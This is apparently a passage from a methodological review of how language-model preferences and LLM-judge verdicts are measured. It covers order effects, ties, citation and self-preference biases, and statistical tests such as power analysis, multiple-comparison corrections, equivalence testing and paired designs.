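The longest argument was over the question's wording. Mazeika and colleagues calculate exchange rates between lives from models' choices between states of the world, and report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten Christian lives for one atheist life. The critic objected that the question doesn't say what happens to the people in the other option, so a model might treat it as a choice between two pieces of news rather than about whom to save. News that someone has recovered from a rare disease also reveals that they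 had it, so a model could prefer one piece of news to another without valuing one person's life more.

The critic reran the experiment with prompts that stated both consequences, for example that one group survives and the other dies. The differences shrank considerably:

| GPT-4o's exchange rate | Original wording | Both consequences stated |
|---|---|---|
| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |
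| US lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |

The first author replied that the two wordings describe different states of the world, so the utilities should differ somewhat. He also expected the model's answers to change when it could reason first, and reported that reasoning brought the exchange rates much closer to one. He saw this as a difference between quick and considered values, and said both could be meaningful.

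Mazeika and colleagues provide some evidence that utilities are stable. They translated the questions into six other languages, varied the wording and the labels, and placed the questions inside long software engineering tasks. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini remained highly correlated throughout. But the correlation can stay high while an exchange rate changes a lot, because the rate depends on a few comparisons and the correlation depends on all of them. The critic's rankings of the groups in the table also stayed the same while the sizes of the gaps changed.

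For research on ties, the sizes of the gaps between outcomes matter more than their rankings. Two outcomes that are nearly equal under one wording may be clearly unequal under another, so researchers who use a fitted scale to find equal options need to test them with the same wording they used to fit it. They also need to allow for errors in the fit, which can make unequal outcomes look equal. The critic noticed that the scale sometimes placed $600,000 above $800,000 when the model had not compared the two directly, and the first author attributed this to ordinary noise.

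#### Adding a third option

Preferences can also change in strength when the wording stays almost the same. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the original two. This addition shouldn't affect how strongly a model prefers one of the original portfolios over the other, but it did in all twelve models tested. In Gemma 4 31B, the study's index corresponds to a shift of about 2.7 in log-odds, more than the average content gap between portfolios of equal fitted utility.

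The researchers had already cancelled the effect of position by averaging over both orders, so order effects can't explain the shift. The preference gap that remains after averaging therefore doesn't depend only on the content of the two options. When two options are close, adding a third may change which of them the model prefers.

### Whether fitted utilities motivate a model

A scale may predict a model's choices well without describing anything the model tries to bring about. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether seven models would work harder for outcomes they ranked highly. They first fitted utilities for religions, animal species, countries and policies, using the same kind of Thurstonian model. The utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of held-out choices, and at least 88.9% for every model and topic.

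The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated texts from Chinese into English. The prompt presented each task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three other models compared the two texts in both orders and were not shown which outcome each prompt contained.

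| Comparison | How often the first text won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator against "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%). The other results show that the models could write better or worse and that the judges could tell the difference. The results for harmful outcomes also show that a stated consequence can affect the quality of the work. But Zhou and Ackerman chose these outcomes because models had probably been trained to oppose them, without regard to each model's own ranking.

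The fitted utilities seem to describe how a model answers choice questions and to have little influence on how hard it works. Someone can prefer an outcome without working harder for it. A novelist, for example, may care which charity receives the prize money and still write the same book. The models may also have responded as if the sponsor were fictional, but the same could be true of the original choice questions, where nobody receives a car or $3,000 either.

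If GPT-4o slightly prefers the car but picks the $3,000 because it comes first, the order effect has distorted its choice, since the $3,000 is worse by the model's own ranking. But if that ranking doesn't motivate the model in other tasks, there is little reason to think the order effect has kept it from getting something it wants.

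## Judges given equivalent answers or allowed to declare a tie

Zhou and Ackerman used other language models to compare their essays, now a common way to grade text. Developers use such judges to rank chatbots, pick the best of several drafts and sort documents, because a model costs far less than a human reader, as *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) notes. Judging also suits equal-options controls, since researchers can write two answers with the same content and see whether the judge treats them as equal.

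Some judges are allowed to answer "tie", which seems to remove the need for a tie-breaking rule because a judge with no preference no longer has to pick a side. *BayesJudge* includes a proof that forced choices alone can't show how often a judge has no preference. For example, a judge that picks answer A in 60% of forced choices may prefer A in 60% of cases and B in 40%. Or it may prefer A in 20% of cases, have no preference in the other 80%, and pick A in half of those. A tie option distinguishes the two possibilities, provided that the judge answers "tie" whenever it has no preference and only then.

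Judges may also choose a side when their own scores suggest a tie. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 scored answers one at a time from 0 to 100, then compared them in pairs with "tie" allowed. In 3,662 pairs, it had scored both answers equally although a reference standard favoured one. When it compared these answers directly, it picked a side in 97.9% of the pairs, with an accuracy of 78.5%. The equal scores had missed real differences, so such scores are weak evidence that two answers are equal.

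### Equivalent answers with and without citations

*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* tests the tie option on pairs of answers that differ in known ways. The researchers took answers to general-knowledge and financial questions and made a second version of each, adding source titles, citation markers or blocks of evidence but no new facts. They asked three judges which version was better overall and allowed them to declare a tie.

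On the general-knowledge pairs, GPT-5.5 chose the cited version in 85.8% of comparisons, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash in 47.2%. Nearly all the other verdicts were ties. GPT-5.5's rate differed by only 2.7 percentage points between the two orders, so position can't explain its choices. It seems to prefer answers with citations, which is reasonable if the reader wants to check the sources. The two versions are therefore equal only when judged on content alone.

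When one version was longer but had no citations and no extra substance, all three judges chose the shorter one at least 92% of the time.

The researchers then tried to stop the judges from rewarding citations, using five increasingly strict instructions. They tested these on two sets of 100 pairs in which both answers reached the same correct conclusion:

- In the near-equal pairs, the plain answer was slightly more specific. At least one of two human readers called 96% of these pairs a tie.
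- In the unequal pairs, the cited answer left out or weakened a necessary step. Both readers preferred the plain answer in 91 of these pairs.

The first figure in each table cell is the share of near-equal pairs that the judge called a tie, and the second is the share of unequal pairs in which it picked the better answer.

| Instruction | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
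| Choose the better answer overall | 32.2% / 100% | 51.5% / 100% | 70% / 99.5% |
| Don't prefer an answer just because it looks cited | 78.5% / 100% | 80.5% / 97.5% | 97.5% / 96.5% |
| Ignore citations, length and polish | 99.5% / 99% | 93% / 91% | 98% / 82.5% |
| Judge correctness first, then support and reasoning | 99% / 99% | 98.5% / 71.5% | 99% / 79% |
| Declare a tie if both conclusions are correct | 100% / 2% | 100% / 11% | 99.5% / 15% |

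Under the third instruction, GPT-5.5 declared nearly all the ties it should have and rarely missed the better answer. Claude and DeepSeek also declared ties but missed the better answer more often, in 9% and 17.5% of comparisons respectively.

The judges in the last row may still have noticed differences between the answers. Their instruction told them to declare a tie even when one answer had better reasoning, and they mostly did. The researchers call this instruction a stress test and don't recommend it. They also reworded the instructions for Claude on 50 financial pairs. Claude declared no ties under a faithful rewording of the fourth instruction, but declared a tie on every pair under a version that required one whenever the final answers matched. A tie may therefore reflect the instruction's definition of "equal" more than the judge's preferences.

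The fourth instruction is more informative because it lets the judge use the quality of the reasoning to decide. Claude still declared a tie in 57 of its 200 comparisons of unequal pairs. These ties covered 42 of the 100 pairs, and at least 27 of the 42 were ties in one order only. For DeepSeek, at least 24 of 33 tied pairs were ties in one order only. At temperature 0, random variation is unlikely to explain so many changes between orders, so order appears to have a separate effect on whether a judge declares a tie. The ties also bore little relation to which pairs people found close, as only five of Claude's 42 tied pairs were among the nine that the human readers had called ties.

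Another method uses two calls to the model. The first turns both answers into records that omit the citations but keep the conclusion, facts and reasoning, and note any missing support. The second compares the records. With this method, the three judges picked the better answer in 97% to 100% of comparisons of unequal pairs. In a separate test of complete answers with and without citations, they declared ties in 400, 399 and 372 of 400 comparisons. The method costs five to six times as much as a single call. The first call may also settle the verdict, since it already records which answer lacks support.

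### Indifference, caution or habit

People also declare ties, more often when the options are close. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examines votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two chatbots. The median tie rate was 11.4% across pairs of chatbots and 21.1% among closely matched pairs.

The 24 models in *Mind the Gap* gave neutral answers far more often, between 48.2% and 100% of the time. Those questions compared values such as truthfulness and privacy in the abstract. Qwen-3-8B mostly answered "depends", while Gemma-3-4B answered "equal preference" in about 70% of cases. In concrete dilemmas where these values conflicted, versions of Mistral-3-8B stayed neutral in nearly every case, but Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 usually picked a side.

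If a neutral answer means the model is indifferent, forcing it to choose in the same comparison produces only a tie-break, which adds noise to a ranking of its values. Leaving out neutral comparisons should then make the ranking better predict the model's choices in dilemmas, and it did. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation between this ranking and the one based on dilemmas rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. But when models could also stay neutral in the dilemmas, the correlation for many of them fell to zero or below, because they made too few choices to produce a reliable ranking.

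This result suggests that neutral answers mark weak or unsettled preferences, not just indifference. Someone who would have a clear preference in every actual case could still sensibly answer "depends" when asked whether truthfulness matters more than privacy. People also choose middle answers in surveys for different reasons. According to research summarised in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025), they may hold a middling view, be undecided, or prefer not to reveal their opinion.

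A model that has learned to avoid taking sides might decline to answer even when it has a preference. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) offers some evidence of this from tests of social bias that compared two options and let models choose "Prefer not to answer". Adding this option rarely changed the results by more than 5 percentage points, and the choices that models still made closely resembled their forced choices. If the option had mainly removed ties that a model otherwise settled in one direction, the remaining choices should have leaned less in that direction. The small change is consistent with models declining regardless of how strongly they lean, but it could also occur if the forced tie-breaks had split much like the other choices.

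That option always came last, so some models may have favoured or avoided it because of its position. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* shows how to check for this. It offers four answers, including separate ones for "indifferent" and "not enough information", and varies their codes and positions. An indifferent model should keep choosing "indifferent" when that answer's code or position changes.

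Neutral answers that come from indifference should become more common as the options get closer, while those that come from caution should depend more on the topic. With the fourth instruction in the citation study, Claude declared ties in 98.5% of near-equal comparisons and 28.5% of unequal ones. This is roughly what we would expect from indifference, although the order of the options affected many of the ties on unequal pairs.

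### Confident answers that contradict each other

Researchers who don't offer a tie sometimes treat a judge's inconsistent choices as one. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, had four small open models choose which of two passages was more relevant to a search query. Human assessors had given the passages different grades. In 24% to 45% of pairs, depending on the model and the set of queries, the model chose a different passage when the passages' order changed, which the researchers counted as a tie. In about three quarters of these ties, the model's confidence exceeded 0.95 in both orders.

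Confidence here is the probability the model assigns to its answer. It measures how predictable the answer is, not how much better the model rates one passage than the other. Someone who always puts on their left shoe first is predictable, but they don't like the left shoe more than the right.

In the log-odds model from the first section, a tie can produce high confidence. A probability of 95% corresponds to log-odds of 2.94, so if the content gap is zero, any order effect above 2.94 gives a confidence above 95% in both orders. A preference distortion can do the same. With a content gap of 1 and an order effect of 4 towards the first passage, the model picks the first passage with 99.3% confidence when it is preferred and 95.3% when it isn't. High confidence in both orders therefore shows only that the order effect exceeds the content gap by at least 2.94.

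The exact probabilities give more information than the threshold does. In that example, the log-odds of the preferred passage are 5 in one order and −3 in the other, whereas in a tie they would be equal and opposite.

Yu and colleagues interpret contradictory choices as a sign that the model treats the passages as equally relevant. However, the models contradicted themselves on nearly a third of the pairs that set a top-graded passage against an irrelevant one. When a model chose the same passage in both orders, it was right 85% to 93% of the time, so it could often tell good passages from bad ones. Some of the supposed ties may be preferences that were overridden by the order of the passages.

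### Which questions produce ties

In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) studied how temperature affects ties. Their judges chose between two answers, one of which was correct. Each set of four votes covered two wordings of the prompt, with the answers in both orders for each, and counted as a tie if it split two against two. For Qwen3.6-27B, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 raised the share of tied sets from 19% to 39%.

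The increase in ties came almost entirely from questions on which Qwen had favoured one answer only weakly at temperature 1. Ties rose by 36.8 points where the two answers' shares had differed by no more than 25 percentage points, but by 0.7 points where Qwen had favoured the correct answer by more than that. In 905 of the 929 ties that Feng and colleagues collected at temperature 0, all four votes went to whichever answer came first.

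As with the wall colours, a weak lean at temperature 1 can also come from a strong order effect. Ties therefore occur on questions where the content gap is small compared with the order effect, even if it isn't small in itself.

The number of ties also depends on the judge. For Gemma 4 31B, the share of ties barely changed, from 6.9% to 7.8%.

How researchers score these ties can change their conclusions. Lowering the temperature appeared to reduce Qwen's accuracy by 1.9 points when a tie counted as no answer, and to raise it by 8.0 points when a coin toss settled each tie. Neither change is clearly different from zero, but the 9.8-point gap between them is, and it comes entirely from the scoring rule.

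### Models choosing between human and model-written text

In 2025, Laurito and colleagues reported an "AI–AI bias", a tendency of language models to prefer text written by language models. Five models described products, scientific papers and films. Each model then chose between a model's description of an item and a person's, seeing each pair in both orders. All five favoured the model-written product descriptions much more than human judges did. The models chose GPT-4's descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people did so 36% of the time.

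Dmitrij Żatuchin reanalysed the choices in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, counting an item as decided by content if the model chose the same text in both orders and by position if it chose the same position both times. The original data allow this for 27 runs, each with one model's descriptions and one model choosing. Position decided between 8% and 84% of the items in a run, with a median of 40%.

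An item decided by position counts as one win for each side, so these items pull the overall result towards 50%. For example, if position decides 40% of items and the model-written text wins 90% of the rest, that text gets 74% of all choices. Removing the items decided by position changed a run's result by 14.5 percentage points on average and by 42.4 at most.

Removing those items can also exaggerate a preference. For a single pair at temperature 1, the log-odds of choosing text a in both orders rather than text b in both orders are (content gap + order effect) + (content gap − order effect), or twice the content gap. With the first section's content gap of 0.5 and order effect of 2, the judge chooses a in 73% of the consistent cases, but would choose it only 62% of the time if order had no effect. Averaging over the two orders instead understates the preference.

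#### Whether models favour their own text

Żatuchin then tested whether each model preferred its own text to that of other models. A simple comparison would be misleading because every model may favor GPT-4's writing, and some models may favor model-written text in general more than others do. After adjusting for both, he found no clear preference for a model's own writing, as models chose their own text 1.9 percentage points more often than expected (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). In simulations with a true preference of 5 points, the test detected it 97% of the time, so an average preference that large is unlikely for these five models.

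In individual comparisons, the effect of position can look like a model's dislike of its own writing. Llama 3.1 70B chose its own product descriptions over human ones 63% of the time, about 20 points less often than it chose other models' descriptions over human ones. Position probably explains this gap, since it decided 72% of the items with Llama's own text and only 26% of the others. Among the items that content decided, Llama chose its own text 2 points more often than other models' text. Across the four sets of runs where Żatuchin could make this comparison, position decided items with a model's own text about as often as items with other text.

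The models all date from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin used the original study's public data. He discloses that he runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands.

### Texts that researchers assume to be equal

The human and model-written descriptions covered the same items but may have differed in quality, so the models' preference for model-written text could be a bias or a response to better writing. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* explains that comparison data alone can't separate a judge's presentation preferences from the quality of the text. If longer answers keep winning, they may be better, or the judge may favor length. Separating the two requires an assumption from outside the data. The citation pairs supply one, because the researchers know exactly what they added to one version.

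In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had models rewrite only the summary at the top of 2,245 human-written resumes. Each model then chose between its own summary and the human one. Both summaries described the same candidate but could differ in quality, so the researchers adjusted for length, style and similarity to the rest of the resume, and had people rate some of the pairs. They report a preference for the model's own summary of 67% to 82% across the main models. These figures are differences between selection rates, so if the summaries were equally good, the models would be choosing their own about 84% to 91% of the time. Any difference in quality that the adjustments missed would still count as bias.

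Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to find answers of equal quality by having GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate each answer from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points. But the two models' scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, so many pairs counted as equal may differ in quality. Human readers agreed with the classification for 79.8% of pairs in a sample that the researchers had chosen to be difficult.

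Yang and colleagues also checked that each judge could recognise a much better answer, since a judge that picks at random would otherwise look unbiased. They then compared how often each judge chose its own answers with a baseline from pairs that contained none of its answers. According to *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, eight of their 20 judges favoured their own answers and nine were biased against them. A general habit of breaking ties in favour of one's own text would not produce this mix.

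*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) measures how much a model favours its own answer without needing equal answers. It compares the rank that the model gives its answer with the average rank that other judges give it. If the others rank the answer third on average and the model ranks it second, the model has favoured it by one place. This controls for the answer's quality, because every judge ranks the same text, but not for the other judges' tastes. If they all dislike long answers, a model that writes at length and doesn't mind length in others will appear to favour itself.

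## What a few hundred trials can show

GPT-4o-mini chose Aqua Mist over Soft Sky Blue in 53% of 600 trials, which Yin and colleagues count as a tie. Claude 3 Haiku chose Sky Blue over Robin's Egg Blue in 54% of 600 trials, which they count as a preference. The two results differ by only about ten choices. The number of trials and the choice of statistical test can therefore determine whether order seems to have distorted a preference or broken a tie.

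Except where the text credits a source, the margins, sample sizes and rechecked tests below are new calculations based on published figures.

### How small a preference 600 trials can detect

A model that picks each of two options with equal probability will rarely split 600 choices exactly in half. The share of choices going to one option has a standard error, or typical deviation from 50%, of √(0.25/600), which is 2.0 percentage points. About 95% of the time, the share falls within 1.96 standard errors of 50%, or 4.0 points either way. With 100 trials, that margin is 9.8 points.

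If the model's true share is 54%, at the edge of this margin, about half of all experiments with 600 trials will observe a smaller share and find nothing significant. Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect, known as 80% power. The table shows how many trials this takes if order has no effect and the test allows 5% false positives.

| True share | Trials needed for 80% power | Chance of detecting it with 600 trials |
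|---|---|---|
| 60% | 190 | over 99% |
| 55% | 780 | 69% |
| 53% | 2,200 | 31% |
| 52% | 4,900 | 16% |
| 51% | 19,600 | 8% |

An experiment of this size also exaggerates the small preferences it detects. In 600 trials, an option needs at least 325 wins to count as significantly preferred, so a true share of 53% is either missed or measured as at least 54.2%.

### One-sided and two-sided tests

A p-value is the probability that a true tie would produce a result at least as lopsided as the one observed. A one-sided test counts only results that favour one particular option, while a two-sided test counts results that favour either. For a choice between two options, the two-sided p-value is twice the one-sided p-value.

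Yin and colleagues don't say whether their tests for hidden preferences were one-sided or two-sided, but we can work it out from their numbers. For GPT-4o-mini's two blues they report p = 0.118, which matches a one-sided test on 315 wins in 600. A two-sided test would give 0.236. Their p-values for resumes fit two-sided tests. The same count, 325 of 600, seems to occur in both experiments, with a p-value of 0.023 for Claude's Ideal colours and 0.045 for Llama's Weak resumes.

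A one-sided test is appropriate when researchers predict the winner before they collect the data. Nothing in the paper suggests that they did so here, and there is no obvious reason to expect Sky Blue to beat Robin's Egg Blue. If researchers see which colour leads and then test in that direction, they will call a true tie significant 10% of the time rather than the intended 5%.

With two-sided tests, seven of the eight significant colour pairs remain significant. The exception is Llama's preference for Creamy Yellow over Light Yellow, whose p-value rises from 0.039 to about 0.08.

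The effect sizes for colours and resumes aren't comparable either. Both tables use Cohen's h, which measures the distance between two proportions. For colours, that is the distance between the winner's share and 50%, while for resumes it is the distance between the winner's share and the loser's, which is twice as large. Claude's 64% for Pale Linen and GPT-4o-mini's 57% for one of its Good resumes therefore both appear as 0.28. On the scale used for colours, the resume's effect size would be 0.14.

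### Twelve tests at once

Each test of a true tie has a 5% chance of a false positive, so twelve such tests have a 46% chance of producing at least one. Holm's correction keeps this chance at 5% or less. It compares the smallest of the twelve p-values with 0.05/12, the next with 0.05/11, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

Three of the twelve colour pairs remain significant after the correction, and these have the largest leans: Hot Pink over Burgundy for Llama, and Pale Linen over Oyster and Black over Hot Pink for Claude. GPT-4o-mini's two shares of 56% narrowly miss significance, with p-values of about 0.0062 against a limit of 0.0056. Of the five resume pairs that were significant before the same correction, four remain so.

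Holm's method is strict because it limits the chance of even one false positive. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which Rozado uses, instead limits the expected proportion of false positives among the significant results. Six of the colour pairs would remain significant under it.

Some of the nine pairs that fail Holm's correction probably involve real preferences, although a chi-squared test of all nine can't identify which. The test measures each pair's lean in standard errors, squares it, and adds up the results. Nine true ties would give a total of about 9 on average, but the wins implied by the published p-values give about 32. Ties would produce a total that large about once in 6,000 experiments.

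### Analysing each order separately

All of these tests pool the two orders. If a model nearly always takes whichever colour comes first, its pooled choices look like coin tosses. But the order predicts almost every choice, so a few exceptions that all favour the same colour are strong evidence of a preference.

In a true tie, the model picks the first-listed option equally often in both orders, so researchers can test for a preference by comparing the two rates. The estimated lean is the same as in the pooled test, because the difference between the rates is always twice the distance between the order-averaged share and 50%. The margin of error is smaller because the pooled test assumes that each choice is as unpredictable as a coin toss, whereas the comparison uses the much smaller variation within each order.

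The next table shows how many trials each method needs for an 80% chance of detecting a content gap of 0.5. It uses the log-odds model from the first section and assumes equal numbers of trials in each order.

| Order effect | Order-averaged share of the preferred option | Trials needed, comparing orders | Trials needed, pooling orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 130 | 130 |
| 2 | 55% | 310 | 560 |
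| 3 | 52% | 720 | 2,500 |
| 4 | 51% | 1,800 | 14,000 |

The order effect makes the preference harder to detect with either method, but pooling requires far more trials. Cai and colleagues prove that, under this model, an option's average share across both orders exceeds 50% exactly when the content favours that option, so averaging never reverses a preference. The pooled test would therefore get the direction right with enough trials, but few researchers run 14,000.

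#### What 315 of 600 could hide

The result for GPT-4o-mini's two blues may depend on the choice of test. Aqua Mist won 315 of 600 trials. The model could have reached that total by picking Aqua Mist all 300 times it came first and Soft Sky Blue 285 of the 300 times it came first. All 15 exceptions to the model's habit of picking the first option would then favour Aqua Mist. Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance alone would distribute the exceptions so unevenly, would give p = 0.00005 for these choices, while the pooled test gives p = 0.236.

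This split is hypothetical but plausible. Yin and colleagues' tables don't give the counts for each order, but in the 100 trials they report by position, GPT-4o-mini chose whichever of these colours came first 98 times. If Aqua Mist won 315 trials in total, the rate at which it was chosen when listed first must have exceeded Soft Sky Blue's by 15 in 300. This difference is more informative when the model's overall first-choice rate is higher, because there are fewer exceptions. Even if the overall rate was only 93%, the comparison between orders gives p = 0.02. So unless the model's tendency to choose the first option was much weaker in the later trials, it probably preferred Aqua Mist despite the apparent tie.

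The same reasoning applies to some of the pairs that were not significant after Holm's correction. GPT-4o-mini chose the first of its Fair colours in 89 of 100 trials. If it chose the first colour at the same rate in all 600 trials, its 56% for Gentle Coral means that it chose Gentle Coral about 95% of the time when that colour was listed first, and Buttercream Yellow about 83% of the time when that one was. The p-value would then fall from 0.006 to below 0.0001, and the result would still be easily significant after the correction.

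#### Published results in both forms

For comparisons between men and women, the paper does report the counts by order, and the two methods can give different results. GPT-4o-mini chose the woman in 139 of 256 pairs of Mediocre resumes, or 54%, which isn't significant when Yin and colleagues pool the orders (p = 0.189). But the model almost always picked the second candidate in this tier, and all 11 times it picked the first, that candidate was a woman. Comparing the orders gives p = 0.0008.

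Order had little effect for Claude's Best resumes, and the p-value is about 10⁻¹¹ whether the orders are pooled or compared. For Claude's Good resumes, where order mattered a great deal, the p-value is 3 × 10⁻⁵ when the orders are pooled and 4 × 10⁻⁹ when they are compared.

#### Rates near 0% or 100%

The usual error bars are unreliable for a count such as 300 of 300. The standard error of a share p in n trials is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is zero when p is 100%. Yet a model whose true rate of choosing the first option is 99% would have about a 5% chance of choosing it in all 300 trials. The log-odds of 300 out of 300 are also infinite, and Cai and colleagues note that fitting their statistical model to such one-sided data may have no finite solution.

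Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, warn more generally about error bars based on the central limit theorem, the result that averages of many observations follow a bell curve. They find that these error bars work for benchmarks with thousands of examples but are usually far too small for those with fewer than a few hundred. They recommend other frequentist and Bayesian methods, and provide software for the Bayesian ones.

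For choices between two options, the accuracy of the bell curve approximation depends less on the number of trials than on how often the rarer answer occurs. The approximation is excellent for 600 choices that split almost evenly. It is much worse for 300 choices that are all the same, so the comparison of the two blues uses an exact test.

### Evidence that a pair is a tie

Yin and colleagues acknowledge that a share very close to 50% may be hard to tell apart from a fragile preference, but they still count a pair as a tie when the share does not differ significantly from 50%. If the true share were 53%, the result would not be significant in 69% of 600-trial experiments, even if no order effect obscured the preference.

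To support a claim of indifference, researchers need an equivalence test. They first choose the largest lean they would still treat as a tie, such as 2 percentage points either side of 50%. They then run two one-sided tests, one to rule out shares below 48% and one to rule out shares above 52%. If both succeed, the data support a tie within that limit. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between 48% and 52%.

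If the true share is exactly 50%, a pair needs about 5,400 trials to have an 80% chance of passing this test. With 600 trials, the 90% interval for a share near 50% extends 3.4 points in each direction, so no result can pass. With a looser limit of 5 points, a pair needs about 860 trials for the same chance. Of the five colour pairs without a significant lean in a two-sided test, only one, Claude's Pistachio and Pale Periwinkle, would pass at that limit, and it would pass narrowly.

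#### Setting the limit in the right units

A limit on how far the share is from 50% can be misleading when order affects the choice. With an order effect of 4, a content gap of 1 gives the preferred option a share of only 52%, compared with 73% if order had no effect. A large enough experiment could therefore show that the share is within about 2 points of 50% even though the model has a strong preference.

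Stating the limit as a content gap avoids this. Researchers can estimate the gap from the first-choice rates in the two orders and check whether its 90% interval lies within, say, 0.5 of zero. An 80% chance of confirming a true tie then takes about 140 trials with no order effect, 330 with an order effect of 2, and 1,900 with an order effect of 4. A limit of 0.5 is generous, since a gap that size would give one option 62% of choices when there is no order effect. A limit of 0.08, which corresponds to a 52% share, brings the number of trials back to 5,400 even with no order effect.

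Bayesian methods give probabilities instead of a pass or fail. If every possible share is equally likely at the start, 315 wins in 600 trials give an 89% probability that the true share is above 50%, and a 39% probability that it is within 2 points of 50%. The second figure would be higher for someone who already thought an exact tie was likely. Both figures come from pooling the choices and treating them as coin tosses, which hides any difference between the orders in which the options were presented.

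### Two choices about the same CVs

Rozado's main result comes from a large enough sample. Women were chosen in 56.9% of 30,690 choices, with a margin of error of about 0.6 points if the choices are independent. His test does overstate the strength of this evidence, but not because the sample is too small.

He used a two-proportion z-test, which is designed for two separate samples, such as the recovery rates of patients on two drugs. Here the two proportions are the women's share and the men's share, and each choice of a woman is also a rejection of a man, so the second proportion is 100% minus the first. When one is too high by chance, the other is too low by the same amount, and the test doesn't account for this. If the choices are independent, this inflates z by a factor of the square root of 2, so the reported z of 34.0 should be 24.0.

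A z of 24 is still overwhelming evidence, but the correction can matter for a single model, which made about 1,400 choices. If a model had no gender preference, this test would wrongly find one 17% of the time instead of 5%, before any correction for multiple tests. The results closest to the significance threshold are most likely to change, possibly including those for some of the 14 models that seemed to favour the label "Candidate A" or "Candidate B".

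The reported effect sizes, 0.28 for gender and 0.55 for coming first, also compare the two shares with each other. Measured against 50%, they are 0.14 and 0.27. This doesn't affect Rozado's confidence interval for the odds of choosing the woman, 1.29 to 1.35, which matches what a single sample of independent choices would give.

#### Why the choices aren't independent

Each pair of CVs produces two linked choices, and only pairs in which the model chose the woman both times or the man both times show a gender lean. McNemar's test, a paired test, compares only these two groups. The next table shows three imaginary models that each judged 700 pairs. Each model chose the woman in 730 of its 1,400 choices, or 52.1%.

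| Woman both times | Man both times | Same CV both times | p-value, paired test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 35 | 600 | 0.004 |
| 190 | 160 | 350 | 0.12 |
| 365 | 335 | 0 | 0.27 |

The names rarely change the first model's choice, but when they do, the woman usually benefits. They always determine the third model's choice, but it favours women only slightly more often than men, which could easily be chance. Rozado's test gives p = 0.02 for all three models. Treating the 1,400 choices as a single sample of independent choices gives p = 0.11 for all three, which is about right only for the second model.

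The published percentages don't show how many pairs fall into each group. Across all 22 models, the paired z could be as low as 17, if names decided every pair, or as high as 46, if names never led a model to choose the man both times. Rozado's 34 lies inside this range, so his test may have understated the evidence. The lean towards women is real in either case, but for models or professions with small leans, we can't tell whether there is an effect without the counts by pair.

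### Repeats of one prompt and new prompts

The colour experiment used only one wording, so more repeats would make its estimates more precise but wouldn't show whether a preference holds under a different wording.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates these two sources of error. Prediction noise comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, and data noise comes from the choice of questions. Their variances add up to the total. If researchers use m wordings and repeat each one k times, the variance of the average share is:

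variance = (variance between wordings) / m + (variance within a wording) / (m × k)

Repeating a wording reduces only the second term, while adding wordings reduces both. For example, suppose the true share differs between wordings with a standard deviation of 5 points. The margins of error for 600 choices are then:

| Design | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 1 wording, 600 repeats | 10.6 points |
| 10 wordings, 60 repeats | 5.0 points |
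| 60 wordings, 10 repeats | 4.2 points |
| 600 wordings, 1 repeat | 4.0 points |

A researcher who tests only one wording cannot know that the margin is 10.6 points. The usual formula would give 4.0 points because it measures only the variation between repeats.

A standard deviation of 5 points is not extreme. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) asked a model which of two business plans was more likely to succeed, and reworded the question without changing its meaning. Replacing words with synonyms moved the result by about 3 percentage points, which wasn't significant, but rearranging the clauses gave results that differed from those of the other wordings by 8 to 28 points.

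For tasks with a single answer, such as A or B, the suggested minimum is three wordings with ten repeats each. Three to five wordings, with twenty repeats each on two models, are preferred. These budgets suit large effects. The minimum of thirty choices gives an 80% chance of detecting a departure from an even split when the true share is about 75%. With five wordings, the larger budget gives 200 choices, enough to detect a share of about 60%, but only by pooling two models that may have different preferences.

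New wordings are never worse than repeats for estimating an average if each choice costs the same. But repeats still help. Wang finds that when two models answer the same questions, prediction noise is usually larger than data noise, so averaging several answers to each question can add a good deal of statistical power. This is useful when the set of questions is fixed.

#### New pairs of options

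Researchers can't simply average preferences across pairs of options, as they can across wordings, because a lean towards Aqua Mist in one pair and a lean towards Oyster in another have no common direction. Each pair needs enough trials of its own to show whether the model has a preference, and researchers need many pairs to learn how often the order of the options hides a preference.

The colour experiment has many trials but only twelve pairs. Even if those pairs were a random sample, finding preferences in eight of them would put the true proportion between 35% and 90%. If only the three pairs that remain significant after Holm's correction are counted, the range is 5% to 57%. More repeats of these pairs could reveal weaker preferences, but the estimate would still be based on only twelve pairs.

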